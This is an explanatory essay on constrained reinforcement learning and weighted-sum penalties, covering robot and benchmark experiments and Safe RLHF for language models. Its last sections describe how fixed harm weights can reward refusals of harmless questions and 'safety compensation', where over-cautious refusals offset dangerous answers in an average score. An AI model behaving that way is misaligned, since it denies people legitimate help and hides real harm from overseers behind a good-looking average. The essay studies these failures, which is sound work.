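His example has two states, left and right, and two rewards, one for the task and one for safety. In the right state the agent can only stay, which earns 1 on both. In the left state it can stay and earn nothing, or cross to the right, which earns 1 on the task and loses 1 on safety. He gives future rewards no weight, so only the first step counts, and requires the average safety reward to be at least 0.

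Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. If it never crosses, it averages 0.25 on both rewards. If it always crosses, it averages 1 on the task but −0.5 on safety, which breaks the requirement. If it crosses on one in three of its left starts, it averages 0.5 on the task and exactly 0 on safety. This is the highest task return it can get while meeting the requirement, and twice that of the only deterministic policy that meets it.

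With a multiplier λ on safety, crossing scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0. The agent always crosses when λ is below 1 and never crosses when λ is above 1. Crossing and staying tie at λ = 1, so the correct multiplier is 1. It is still 1 if the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, when the best policy crosses two times in three, or 90% of the time, when the best policy crosses one time in nine. Because the multiplier is the same in all three cases while the best policy changes, it can't determine how often the agent should cross.

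Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob chooses each of the three at random with equal probability, Alice breaks even with any strategy, including playing rock every time. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win, so her only safe strategy is to randomise as he does. The multiplier λ corresponds to Bob's strategy. At λ = 1, always crossing scores as well as any other policy, but it leaves safety at −0.5, so any increase in λ would lower its score. Of the policies that tie for the best score at λ = 1, only the solution of the constrained problem has a score that a change in λ can't reduce.

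The difficulty also affects goals other than limits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) covers goals that are convex functions of the visit frequencies, including constrained problems, copying a demonstrator and exploring as widely as possible. It shows that a single reward that depends only on the state and action, and stays the same over time, generally can't express these goals. It recasts them as a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the costs.

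### What the duality theorem equates

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain and colleagues prove that the constrained problem and its weighted counterpart have the same optimal value, and they write that the two trace the same Pareto front. This seems to contradict the argument so far, but the robot example shows how both can be true.

Suppose for the moment that the site limited near-misses to 5 a day on average, and that the robot could mix. The best it could do would be to work fast every other day, for 5 parcels and 5 near-misses. Now define, for each λ,

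d(λ) = the highest value of R − λ(C − 5) over all policies

A policy within the limit has C − 5 at or below zero, so it scores at least R here. Each d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the parcels that any policy within the limit can deliver. The bound is 7.5 at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 2. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 5, the number of parcels the best mixture delivers. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return achievable within the limit, and here it is zero. If the robot had to keep to one way of working, the lowest bound would still be 5, but the best return within the limit would be the careful robot's 3, which leaves a gap of 2 parcels.

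Paternain and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that the set of achievable visit frequencies is convex. Averaging the frequencies of the best policy under a strict limit and the best policy under a loose one therefore gives a policy that meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns. The best policy under that average limit does at least as well, so loosening the limit brings diminishing gains in the best return, a condition the three fixed robots did not meet. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, as the idle robot does.

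By the theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value, 5 parcels, but not necessarily the same optimal policies. At λ = 1, the fast robot, the idle robot and every mixture of the two reach d(λ), but only the half-and-half mixture solves the constrained problem. The two problems trace the same front in the sense that every point on it is best for some λ, but here all the points between the ends share one λ.

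The four researchers who proved the theorem drew this distinction themselves two years later, in the paper where they published the monitoring problem. They prove that every solution of the constrained problem is among the best policies for the weighted problem at the optimal multipliers, and warn that other policies may be too. They expect such ties to be widespread. The weighted problem always has a deterministic best policy, so whenever the constrained problem needs a random one, as it often does, several policies must tie. When only one policy is best at the optimal multiplier, that multiplier does identify the solution. For example, for the speed dial with cost v² and a cost limit of 0.25, the optimal λ is 1 and the only best speed is 0.5.

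The experiment in the 2019 paper doesn't expose the difficulty. An agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges, and Paternain and colleagues require it to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The trained agent takes the safe bridge, and the duality gap shrinks towards zero. The strict optimum would presumably use the unsafe bridge on one trip in a hundred, so the vertex policy of always taking the safe bridge is already almost optimal. Requiring the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with only 50% probability would have been a harder test.

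Paternain and colleagues' theorem covers policies that can assign any probabilities to actions. They show that a network that can closely approximate all such policies loses little, but they concede that most networks in use can't do this, because they generally output the mean of a distribution and sometimes its spread. On the speed dial with a square-root cost, a coin toss between standing still and full speed averages a task return of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, while a steady speed of 0.5 has the same return at a cost of 0.71. A network that can only produce a single bell curve of speeds can't randomise between the two extremes like this, so its outcomes may still have the dents that randomising should have filled.

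### A coin toss every morning

The site's actual limit applies to each day, so a robot that randomises and works fast on 40% of days breaks it on every fast day, or about 12 times in 30 days. The careful robot has 4 near-misses every day and never breaks the limit. The randomising robot's chance of getting through a seven-day week without a violation is 0.6⁷, or about 3%.

| Robot | Average parcels | Average near-misses | Days over the limit |
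|---|---|---|---|
| Careful every day | 3 | 4 | 0% |
| Fast on 40% of days, idle on 60% | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Fast on 50% of days, idle on 50% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The robot could instead do its mixing within the day, by working fast for two fifths of the hours and then stopping, but whether this works depends on what causes the risk. If near-misses were spread evenly over the hours, it would give 4 parcels and about 4 near-misses every day, and the careful robot would be unnecessary. In the previous section's example, though, leaving the dock and coming back brought 2 near-misses, and each parcel added another 0.8. A fast robot that stopped after 4 parcels would then have 5.2 near-misses, just over the limit. If it stopped after 3, it would have 4.4 but deliver no more than the careful robot.

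The mixture looks better if the limit applies to a large group. Suppose a site has 100 robots and allows 500 near-misses a day in total. Sending out 40 fast robots and leaving 60 idle results in 400 near-misses and 400 parcels a day, compared with 300 parcels from 100 careful robots. If each robot independently had a 40% chance of going out fast, more than 50 would do so on about 2% of days and break the limit, so the manager would do better to assign the 40 by rota. Even when the total is within the limit, a person standing next to a fast robot may still face too much risk.

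Szepesvári raises a different objection, that it can be too hard to get people to accept randomness. If chance decides what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and how anyone can explain it. He expects the same problem in autonomous driving. Engineers can make the random choices reproducible with controlled pseudorandom numbers, but that doesn't answer either question.

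Ruling out randomness can also make a suitable policy harder to compute. With random policies, a designer can find the best policy for a small, fully known task by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers do efficiently. Checking whether any deterministic policy without memory satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. Szepesvári cites a result that a constrained problem with n limits has a best policy that randomises in at most n states, so with one limit the agent needs to randomise in at most one state.

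### Adding a reward for randomness

In practice, many training methods already push agents to randomise, by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. A related method subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. In both methods a number β sets the strength of the term. If the robot makes one choice each day, the best policy gives each way of working a probability proportional to

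reference probability × exp((R − λC) / β)

An entropy bonus is the case where the reference weights all options equally. This formula has no sudden switch. With β = 1 and an equal reference, the results for the three robots are as follows.

| λ | Idle | Careful | Fast | Average parcels | Average near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 9% | 80% | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 13% | 64% | 6.8 | 6.9 |
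| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 1.1 | 62% | 15% | 23% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 13% | 10% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Randomising does not remove the problem, though the averages alone can make it look solved because parcels and near-misses now fall gradually as λ rises. At λ = 1, the robot is fast on 42% of days and idle on another 42%, and the careful compromise is its least likely choice. Being careful is never the most likely choice at any λ, because it never has the highest score. With β = 1, no λ makes the robot careful on more than 16% of days.

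The smoothness of the change also depends on β. Comparing only the fast and idle robots, a rise in λ of about 0.44β moves the odds from nine to one in favour of fast to nine to one against. At β = 0.1 that is a rise of 0.044, and the robot is fast on more than 99.9% of days at λ = 0.9 and idle on more than 99.9% at λ = 1.1. At β = 10 and λ = 1 the robot chooses almost evenly among all three, because the bonus for randomness outweighs the task. If designers lower β towards the end of training so that the agent stops experimenting, the abrupt switch from fast to idle returns.

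A reference policy that favours the compromise can make it likely. If the reference is careful on 90% of days and splits the rest equally, the robot is careful on 77% of days at λ = 1 and β = 1, but on only 6% at β = 0.2. The careful behaviour comes entirely from the reference, and the reward works against it at every λ, so the compromise lasts only while the designer keeps the agent close to the reference.

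Lu and colleagues propose adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to the reward. This resolves ties between mixtures, because it adds the curvature that a weighted sum lacks and so gives each set of weights one best policy instead of a whole edge of them. In Qiu and colleagues' two-action task, an entropy bonus makes every pair of weights produce its own probability of choosing each action, so the designer can get any mix by choosing the weights. But the curvature is in the probabilities, so it makes the agent prefer a spread of choices. This doesn't help a manager who wants moderate behaviour every day, because the agent can still be reckless on some days and idle on others.

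In tasks with many steps, entropy can also encourage caution more directly. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies agents that must never enter certain failure states, such as falling off a cliff on a grid. An agent that keeps clear of the edge has more safe actions available at each step, so it can collect more entropy. In the paper's cliff example, raising the temperature (its name for β) moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge and made its route to the target longer. The entropy term produces this compromise between speed and safety because the middle course leaves more options open, which may not be true of every task.

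Massiani and colleagues also find that, without an entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best policy avoid failure altogether. With the bonus, every action keeps some probability, so no finite penalty rules out failure completely. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state matches the solution to the constrained problem, so a designer can get a safe policy by always taking that action.

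The robots give the same result if the designer changes what counts as cost. Suppose the cost is 1 for a day over the limit and 0 for any other day, so that only the fast robot incurs it. Without entropy, the careful robot scores 3, the idle one 0 and the fast one 10 − λ, so the careful robot scores highest for any λ above 7. With β = 1 and λ = 10, the robot is careful on 91% of days and fast on 4.5%. Raising λ to 20 cuts the fast days to about two in a million, while idle days stay near 5%. The robot is careful on most days because the cost now measures the limit that the manager cares about, and the entropy bonus only adds some days on which it does something else.

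## What happens in experiments with simulated agents?

An agent may end up reckless or idle because no weight selects a compromise between task and safety, because the designer missed a narrow range of weights that does, or because training stopped before reaching the best policy. Telling these causes apart requires knowing which outcomes are possible, so the clearest evidence comes from simulated worlds small enough to list every sensible policy.

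### Ten treasures, two answers

Deep Sea Treasure is the best-known world of this kind. Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced it as a benchmark in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and can move up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, worth more the farther away they are, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one. The submarine should reach a valuable treasure in few steps. The number of steps corresponds to near-misses in the delivery robot example.

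| Treasure value | Fewest steps | Value on the straight line between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

All ten outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because each more valuable treasure takes more steps to reach. The line from the nearest treasure to the farthest rises by 123 units of value over 18 steps, or 6.83 per step, and the other eight treasures lie well below it. Van Moffaert and colleagues call the front entirely concave. That isn't strictly true, because the treasures worth 16 and 50 lie above the lines between their neighbours. But they are still about 40 units below the line between the nearest and farthest treasures, which determines whether a fixed weighted sum can favour them.

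If each step subtracts 1 from the score and the designer multiplies the treasure's value by a weight w, the nearest treasure scores w − 1 and the farthest scores 124w − 19. The two tie at w = 18/123, or about 0.146. The submarine should take the nearest treasure below that weight and cross the whole map to the farthest one above it. At the tie, both score −0.85, while the treasure worth 50 scores −6.7.

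Van Moffaert and colleagues tested this in 2013 with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated future return of each action in each state. Their version kept a separate estimate for each objective and combined them using two weights that summed to 1. They tried 11 pairs of weights, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Every treasure weight from 0.4 to 1 led the agent to the farthest treasure, and every weight from 0 to 0.3 led it to the nearest.

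This result differs from the calculation because Van Moffaert and colleagues discounted rewards, multiplying them by 0.9 for every step of delay. Without discounting, and with weights that sum to 1, the two ends tie at a treasure weight of 18/141, or about 0.13, so weights of 0.2 and 0.3 should have sent the submarine to the far end. Discounting shrinks the farthest treasure from 124 to 18.6 and the penalty for its 19 steps to 8.6. This moves the tie to a treasure weight of about 0.303, between the two weightings where the learner's behaviour changed. At 0.3, the nearest treasure scores only 0.07 points higher than the farthest. A designer who changes the discount can therefore move the switching weight a long way without changing the penalty.

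### The 2025 repeat

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran the same map with standard software. They also used 11 weightings and a discount of 0.9, gave each run 400,000 steps and averaged the results over ten random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Every 1,000 steps, they tested what the agent had learned.

The experiments compared the weighted sum with two other methods. Chebyshev scalarisation also uses weights, but it measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal point slightly better than anything seen so far. It multiplies each shortfall by its weight and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Pareto Q-learning uses no weights. For each action it stores a set of outcomes that don't dominate one another, so one training run can learn many policies.

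| Method | Outcomes found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True Pareto front, as listed | 10 | 801.84 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, as in 2013. Shah and Jeewa noticed that the learner found other treasures during training and then lost them, and they suspect that scalarised methods are biased towards certain regions. For the weighted sum, the shape of the front is enough to explain the loss. The eight middle treasures are unsupported compromises, meaning that none is best at any weight, so a learner should abandon them as its estimates improve.

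The Chebyshev result looks more like a learning failure. If the formula scored whole outcomes exactly, using Shah and Jeewa's settings and the best discounted totals as the reference, the 11 weightings would select five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. Their runs ended with the treasures worth 1 and 124 plus one more, usually the one worth 3. When an agent applies the formula one action at a time, the result isn't guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal.

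In 2013, Van Moffaert and colleagues reported that the same formula found eight treasures. They also reported that a single weighting found six, which one finished policy can't do on a map without chance events. They were probably counting policies that the learner followed at different points in training. Anyone who wants one reliable policy at the end should rely more on the lower figure.

Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, which is not on the Pareto front after discounting. That treasure has a discounted value of 6.78 and takes 13 steps to reach. The treasure worth 16 is better on both counts, with a discounted value of 6.89 and a distance of nine steps. The front therefore has nine outcomes at this discount, not ten. Those nine give a hypervolume of 801.84, the same figure that Shah and Jeewa report for the true front.

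Researchers often compare methods by hypervolume, the area that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a poor reference point. A method can score well on this measure even if it finds only extreme tradeoffs. In Shah and Jeewa's table, the weighted sum found only the two extreme outcomes, but it still got 97% of the best possible hypervolume. This is because they chose a reference point so far away (50 steps) that the far treasure alone dominates most of the area. Van Moffaert and colleagues measured from 25 steps without discounting, and by their measure the same two outcomes score 762 out of a possible 1,155, or 66%.

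### The same submarine with different treasures

If the weighted sum fails because of the front's shape, changing the treasure values should fix it. In *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024) used a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front bulges outwards, so that each extra step gains less than the one before. They trained a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, using weighted sums with randomly chosen weights. After about 100,000 steps, their methods covered the whole front, though a few produced stray outcomes when the weight on fuel, their term for the penalty for steps, was close to zero.

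Terekhov and Gulcehre used neural networks and Shah and Jeewa used tables, so the two experiments aren't perfectly matched. But the submarine's task is the same in both, and the weighted sum goes from finding two outcomes to finding them all, as expected from the geometry.

The bulging map was also easy because the results hardly depended on the training settings. They mattered much more in Minecart, a harder task in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the agent gets a separate reward for each. Terekhov and Gulcehre added an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring. With a weight of 0.001 on the bonus, training collapsed in all 12 configurations they tried, while 0.01 worked well. The designer's preferences between ore and fuel don't determine this weight. Training was more dependable when they chose a target level of entropy and let the program adjust the weight to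 maintain it.

### Tasks whose front nobody has listed

Designers seldom know the Pareto front in real problems, and Shah and Jeewa's second task, Four-Room, is closer to that situation. An agent collects red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal, and each kind of shape is a separate objective. The task has too many combinations of position and action for Pareto Q-learning's tables, so Shah and Jeewa compared only the two scalarised methods, with 64 weightings and 800,000 steps per run.

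This time the weighted sum did better. It found 12 distinct outcomes to Chebyshev scalarisation's nine, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 14 and 11), and its hypervolume was 71 against 49. But most of the weighted sum's policies concentrated on red circles, while the Chebyshev policies spread more widely and were weaker overall.

So a weighted sum doesn't always send an agent to one of two extremes. Four-Room may suit a weighted sum because the agent makes many separate decisions about which shapes are worth a detour, like the delivery robot choosing among ten addresses. This is an inference from the task's design, because nobody has listed Four-Room's front. Without that list, the 12 outcomes could be most of the front or a small part of it. Most of the 64 runs either repeated an outcome that another weighting had already given or found no good one.

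In Mountain Car, which Van Moffaert and colleagues used in 2013, training on a weighted sum often produced an idle agent. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The three objectives are to escape quickly, accelerate rarely and reverse rarely. The Pareto-optimal set contains 470 policies. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 25 policies that didn't dominate one another, and Chebyshev scalarisation found 38. At most weightings, the car trained on the weighted sum never left the valley within the 500 steps allowed.

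Van Moffaert and colleagues found that neither method worked when the weight on time was below 0.2. The time penalty is then so small that the car, like the idle delivery robot, maximizes its reward by sitting still. This avoids the penalties for accelerating and reversing.

The discount probably contributed more to the failure than the weights did. With a discount of 0.9, all the time penalties after the hundredth step add up to less than 0.0003, compared with 1 for a single immediate penalty. In Van Moffaert and colleagues' plots, the car needs 100 steps or more to escape the valley, so escaping barely improves its return, while every use of the accelerator lowers it far more. Unless time counts thousands of times as much as the other two objectives, the best policy under this reward is to stay in the valley. The weighted-sum learner may have escaped a few times only because it had not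 finished learning, since its estimates started out deliberately optimistic. A designer who saw only the idle car might spend days adjusting the three weights instead of changing the discount.

To avoid the problem of unknown fronts, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their own in *GraphAllocBench*. The agent runs a simulated city and assigns units of resources, such as water or labour, to competing demands. The researchers choose the formulas that turn production into objectives, so they can make a front smooth, dented or broken into pieces. They tested four methods, each of which trains one policy that takes the user's weights as an input, and measured the share of the ideal hypervolume that each method achieved.

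When each extra unit brought diminishing returns, the four methods reached between 89% and 100% of the ideal. On a problem with dents and gaps in its Pareto front and rewards that appear only after enough production, the best method reached 28% and the worst 7%. On a similarly difficult problem with five objectives, the best reached 30%. Results also varied widely between runs. The 28% average, taken over five seeds, had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

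The best method on both of those hard problems used a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula instead of a weighted sum. Jiang and colleagues chose it because they consider weighted sums ineffective on dented fronts, although they don't publish figures for the comparison. That formula can in principle select the compromise, but using it was not enough to find it. They describe how the failure happens with an objective that gives no reward until production passes five units. The agent often stops after making a few units, short of the threshold, which wastes resources and gains no reward. Many of its outcomes on the dented problem give zero on one objective and less than the maximum on the other. No choice of weights makes such a policy best, since another policy dominates it, so the failure comes from the learning.

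### Penalising motor effort in simulated robots

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested fixed penalties on six simulated robots. Unlike the earlier tasks, these have a cost that the designer wants to keep under a separate limit, like the delivery robot's near-misses. Each robot earns its reward mainly by moving forward. The cost is torque, the turning force that its motors apply, and the aim is to keep average torque under 25% so that the motors last longer. Tessler and colleagues trained each robot for a million steps at four fixed values of λ and compared the results with their own method, which raises λ during training when torque is over the limit and lowers it when torque is under.

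| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 at 30.4% | 65 at 37.4% | 17 at 32.8% | 12 at 2.4% | 73 at 24% |
| Walker | 3,364 at 24.6% | 3,199 at 28.4% | 824 at 13.6% | 266 at 17.8% | 592 at 25.2% |
| Hopper | 2,611 at 31.5% | 1,768 at 31.4% | 866 at 15.7% | 329 at 14.3% | 1,139 at 26% |
| Humanoid | 617 at 28.6% | 617 at 28.1% | 1,152 at 28.5% | 119 at 30.5% | 606 at 24.3% |
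| Half-cheetah | 2,990 at 37.8% | 2,462 at 40.8% | −0.4 at 13.9% | −2.4 at 13.9% | 1,547 at 26.7% |
| Ant | 1,313 at 36.7% | 1,234 at 35.9% | 1,012 at 16.6% | 957 at 16.7% | 1,032 at 15.2% |

Each cell gives the reward and the average torque. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, shows the pattern most clearly. With almost no penalty it runs fast at 41% torque, and at λ = 0.1 it stops moving and earns nothing. With the adjusted λ it earns 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit, so a compromise between speed and torque is possible.

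Training at λ = 0.1 ended at a motionless policy that scored worse on the penalised reward than the fast policy the same algorithm had found without the penalty. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the unpenalised half-cheetah earns about 3 points per step while using 38% of its torque. If the penalty counts torque as a share of the maximum, λ = 0.1 takes off only 0.04 points per step, so the fast policy would still score about 2.95 per step and the motionless one about −0.01. Even if the penalty counts torque in percentage points, the fast policy scores −0.8 and the motionless one −1.4. These figures suggest that the change in behaviour was not a switch between two corners.

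One possible explanation, from Tessler and colleagues, is that a robot with a large torque penalty can learn to save torque before it learns to run, and then get stuck in that behavior. A heavy crash penalty could have the same effect on a car that still drives badly.

Other entries in the table also point to learning failures. Raising λ can never increase the cost of the best policy, yet for five of the six robots, torque increases at some point as λ rises (for the ant, by only 0.1 of a percentage point). At λ = 0.1, the swimmer earns a fifth of the reward it earns without a penalty and uses more torque. A penalty of 0.00001 is too small to matter for any of these robots, so differences between the results at 0 and at 0.00001 mostly reflect variation in training. The hopper and the swimmer each lose about 30% of their reward between those two settings.

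The table supports the claim that the same weight doesn't work across robots. A λ of 0.1 stops the half-cheetah, doesn't change the humanoid's torque and barely changes the swimmer's. Tessler and colleagues think robots that earn high rewards need larger penalties, but λ = 0.1 stops the half-cheetah and not the swimmer, even though the half-cheetah earns about 30 times as much.

The sweep is much weaker evidence on whether a well-chosen fixed weight would have worked. Tessler and colleagues tried no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold gap, and a designer who saw the half-cheetah go from running to standing would naturally search there. The walker met the limit with no penalty (λ = 0) and earned nearly six times as much reward as with the adjusted λ.

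The ant probably stood still at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 100, where it kept three quarters of its reward with less than half the torque. The standard version of this task also gives the ant one point per step for staying upright, so it would score about 1,000 by standing still for the whole episode. It probably stood still with the adjusted λ too, where it scored 1,032. Telling this idling apart from a compromise between task and safety requires looking at the parts of the reward separately.

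Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) report in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that methods using an adjusted multiplier, including Tessler and colleagues', tend to oscillate and exceed their limits in practice, and are very sensitive to their own settings. They also describe how an agent can become idle when the designer rewards it for staying inside a limit as well as penalising it for going over. In their example, a robot has to reach a rock on the other side of a pond, but never gets there if the bonus for avoiding the water is too large.

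### Do robots' fronts have dents?

None of these experiments measured the shape of the front for a walking or running robot. If such fronts bulged outwards almost everywhere, weighted sums could reach most compromises, and failures like the half-cheetah's would come mainly from training. There is some reason for optimism, because the power needed to overcome air resistance rises much faster than speed, and a fixed weight handles that kind of penalty well. But a robot that can only walk or run may have nothing useful between the two, and merely standing up carries a fixed penalty, like the delivery robot's trip from its dock.

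Tessler and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether any fixed weight would favour the compromise policies. For the half-cheetah, a straight line between the motionless result at λ = 0.1 and the fastest run gives a reward of about 1,603 at 26.7% torque, while the policy with the adjusted λ earned 1,547. The swimmer's policy earned 73 against about 75 on the line, and the hopper's earned 1,139 against about 1,880. Taken at face value, these results mean that none of the three would be the best policy at any fixed weight. But results differed by 30% between nearly identical settings, so the gaps of a few per cent for the half-cheetah and swimmer are meaningless. Each policy is also only the best that one training method found, and better policies at the same torque might well lie above the line.

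Terekhov and Gulcehre's experiment with a simulated arm gives weak evidence for the opposite view. The arm has two joints and is rewarded for being close to each of four targets. They compared their weighted-sum methods with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which train a policy to reach a requested outcome and so can, in principle, reach dented parts of a front. Their best network achieved a hypervolume of 3.33 (in units of ten million), against 1.91 for Pareto Conditioned Networks. If the arm's front had deep dents that mattered, Pareto Conditioned Networks should have had an advantage. Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of their lead to their policies choosing actions at random, which the other method's policies don't do. Random policies can fill in dents on average, as the mixtures of fast and idle days did.

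## Does the same thing happen in language models trained to be helpful and harmless?

Language models do end up at both extremes. Some help with harmful requests, and others refuse ordinary questions. Experiments confirm that a badly chosen fixed weight can produce either result. No λ selects the careful robot, but the experiments don't show that every fixed weight fails for language models, and theory gives some reason to doubt that it does.

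### Two scores, one reward

Developers often adjust a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to a prompt, such as a user's question, and a second network learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that this network scores highly.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters compare pairs of replies, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmful. The raters also marked each reply as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. One network, the reward model, learned a helpfulness score R from the helpfulness comparisons. Another, the cost model, learned a harm score C from the harm comparisons and safety labels, with scores above zero for unsafe replies and below zero for safe ones. A fixed weighted-sum reward for one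 reply is then R − λC, so a reply here corresponds to a day in the delivery robot example.

Both scores use the same scale. If one reply scores 1 point more than another, the model predicts that raters would pick it 73% of the time, and a lead of 5 points raises this to 99%. At λ = 1, one point of helpfulness cancels one point of harm. At λ = 5, canceling one point of harm takes five points of helpfulness. If raters would judge a reply more harmful than another 73% of the time, they would have to judge it more helpful 99% of the time for the two replies to earn the same reward.

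### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful replies to 53% of their evaluation prompts. They trained a separate version with λ fixed at each of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each version with the original, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The models trained with the two lowest weights gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and those trained with the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but Dai and colleagues judged the resulting improvements inferior to those from their own method, which adjusts the weight during training. Their method works like the one Tessler and colleagues used on simulated robots, but it limits the average harm score instead of torque. Dai and colleagues plot the win rates for all seven weights but don't give the numbers.

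"Safe RLHF" reports results for the adjusted method after three rounds of training, each with fresh human judgements. The share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Based on human raters' comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the new model's reply about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies, so the change in how λ is set doesn't account for all of these gains.

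### Why the middle weights did worse

A dent in the front can't explain the results at λ = 1 and λ = 2. If the adjusted method's model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained at λ = 1, it also had a higher R − C, so the run at λ = 1 missed a policy that scored better on its own reward. A dent can't cause that, because it can only move the best policy to one end of the front.

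In theory, too, an adjusted weight can't beat the best fixed weight here. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty for straying from the starting model. As an earlier section showed, this penalty gives every λ a single best policy, so the ties that made the right weight useless in the hub-and-regions task don't arise. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that when a model has to keep its average harm score under a limit, the solution is the best policy at one particular λ. A designer who knew that λ in advance could fix it from the start and, with perfect training, get the same model.

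So there must be another explanation. The simplest of several candidates is that the right weight was one Dai and colleagues didn't try, such as 0.7 or 1.4.

The KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its starting point, may also have distorted the comparison. In their adjusted method, Dai and colleagues divide the combined reward by 1 + λ, so the harm score never counts more than 20 times as much as the penalty. Their formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If those runs used the same KL setting of 0.1, the harm score counted 10 times as much as the penalty at λ = 1 and 1,000 times as much at λ = 100. Raising λ would then have let the model drift much further from where it began, as well as making harm more important than helpfulness. Some of the damage at λ = 100 may come from the drift.

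The learned scores also contain errors. On new pairs of replies, the first-round reward model picked the reply that raters preferred 78% of the time, and the cost model picked the more harmful one 74% of the time. Training pushes the language model towards replies that score well, including those that score well by mistake. GPT-4, which had no part in the training reward, judged the results, so a run could reach the best possible R − C and still get a poor rating.

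Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give more direct evidence that training can stop short of the front. They tightened the limit in Dai and colleagues' method by adding a safety margin that grows with the spread of the harm scores. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the margin, using the same reward and cost models, and GPT-4 compared the replies to 100 prompts. The model with the stricter limit won on helpfulness by 55 to 30, with 15 ties, and on harmlessness by 46 to 29, with 25 ties. Tightening a limit can't make the best achievable policy more helpful, so the model with the looser limit must have fallen short of the best available, at least by this judge's standards. With only 100 prompts, though, chance could account for the lead on harmlessness.

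The same paper tested the original method at five average harm limits. It met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the version with the margin met all five. Each result comes from a single training run. Because the weight is adjusted during training, the designer doesn't have to guess λ, but the trained model can still miss the limit.

### How a fixed weight can reward evasion

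A model that refuses every question does no harm but is useless, like the idle robot. Few trained models go that far, though many refuse some harmless questions. One cause is that safe replies have harm scores below zero, so subtracting λC raises the reward, and lower scores raise it more.

Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg. With made-up scores, a plain recipe gets R = 3 and C = −4, and a refusal padded with warnings about hot water gets R = 1 and C = −7. Under the weighted sum R − λC, the recipe earns 3 + 4λ and the refusal earns 1 + 7λ. The refusal therefore wins when λ is above 2/3, even though the recipe was already safe. Hazra and colleagues' robot at the pond failed in the same way.

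Rewarding extra caution can also hide real harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's two replies have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second reply is unsafe. They then took a model whose average was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and found that further training with a limit on the average didn't make it any safer.

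A fixed weight has the same flaw. Those two replies together earn 5λ from the harm term, while two clearly safe replies that each score −2 earn only 4λ. If helpfulness is equal, a model earns more by giving an excessive refusal to one question and a dangerous answer to the other. Its average looks good, much like that of the robot that worked fast on some days and stood idle on others. Peng and colleagues count only harm scores above zero, a change discussed in a later section.

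### Measured refusal rates

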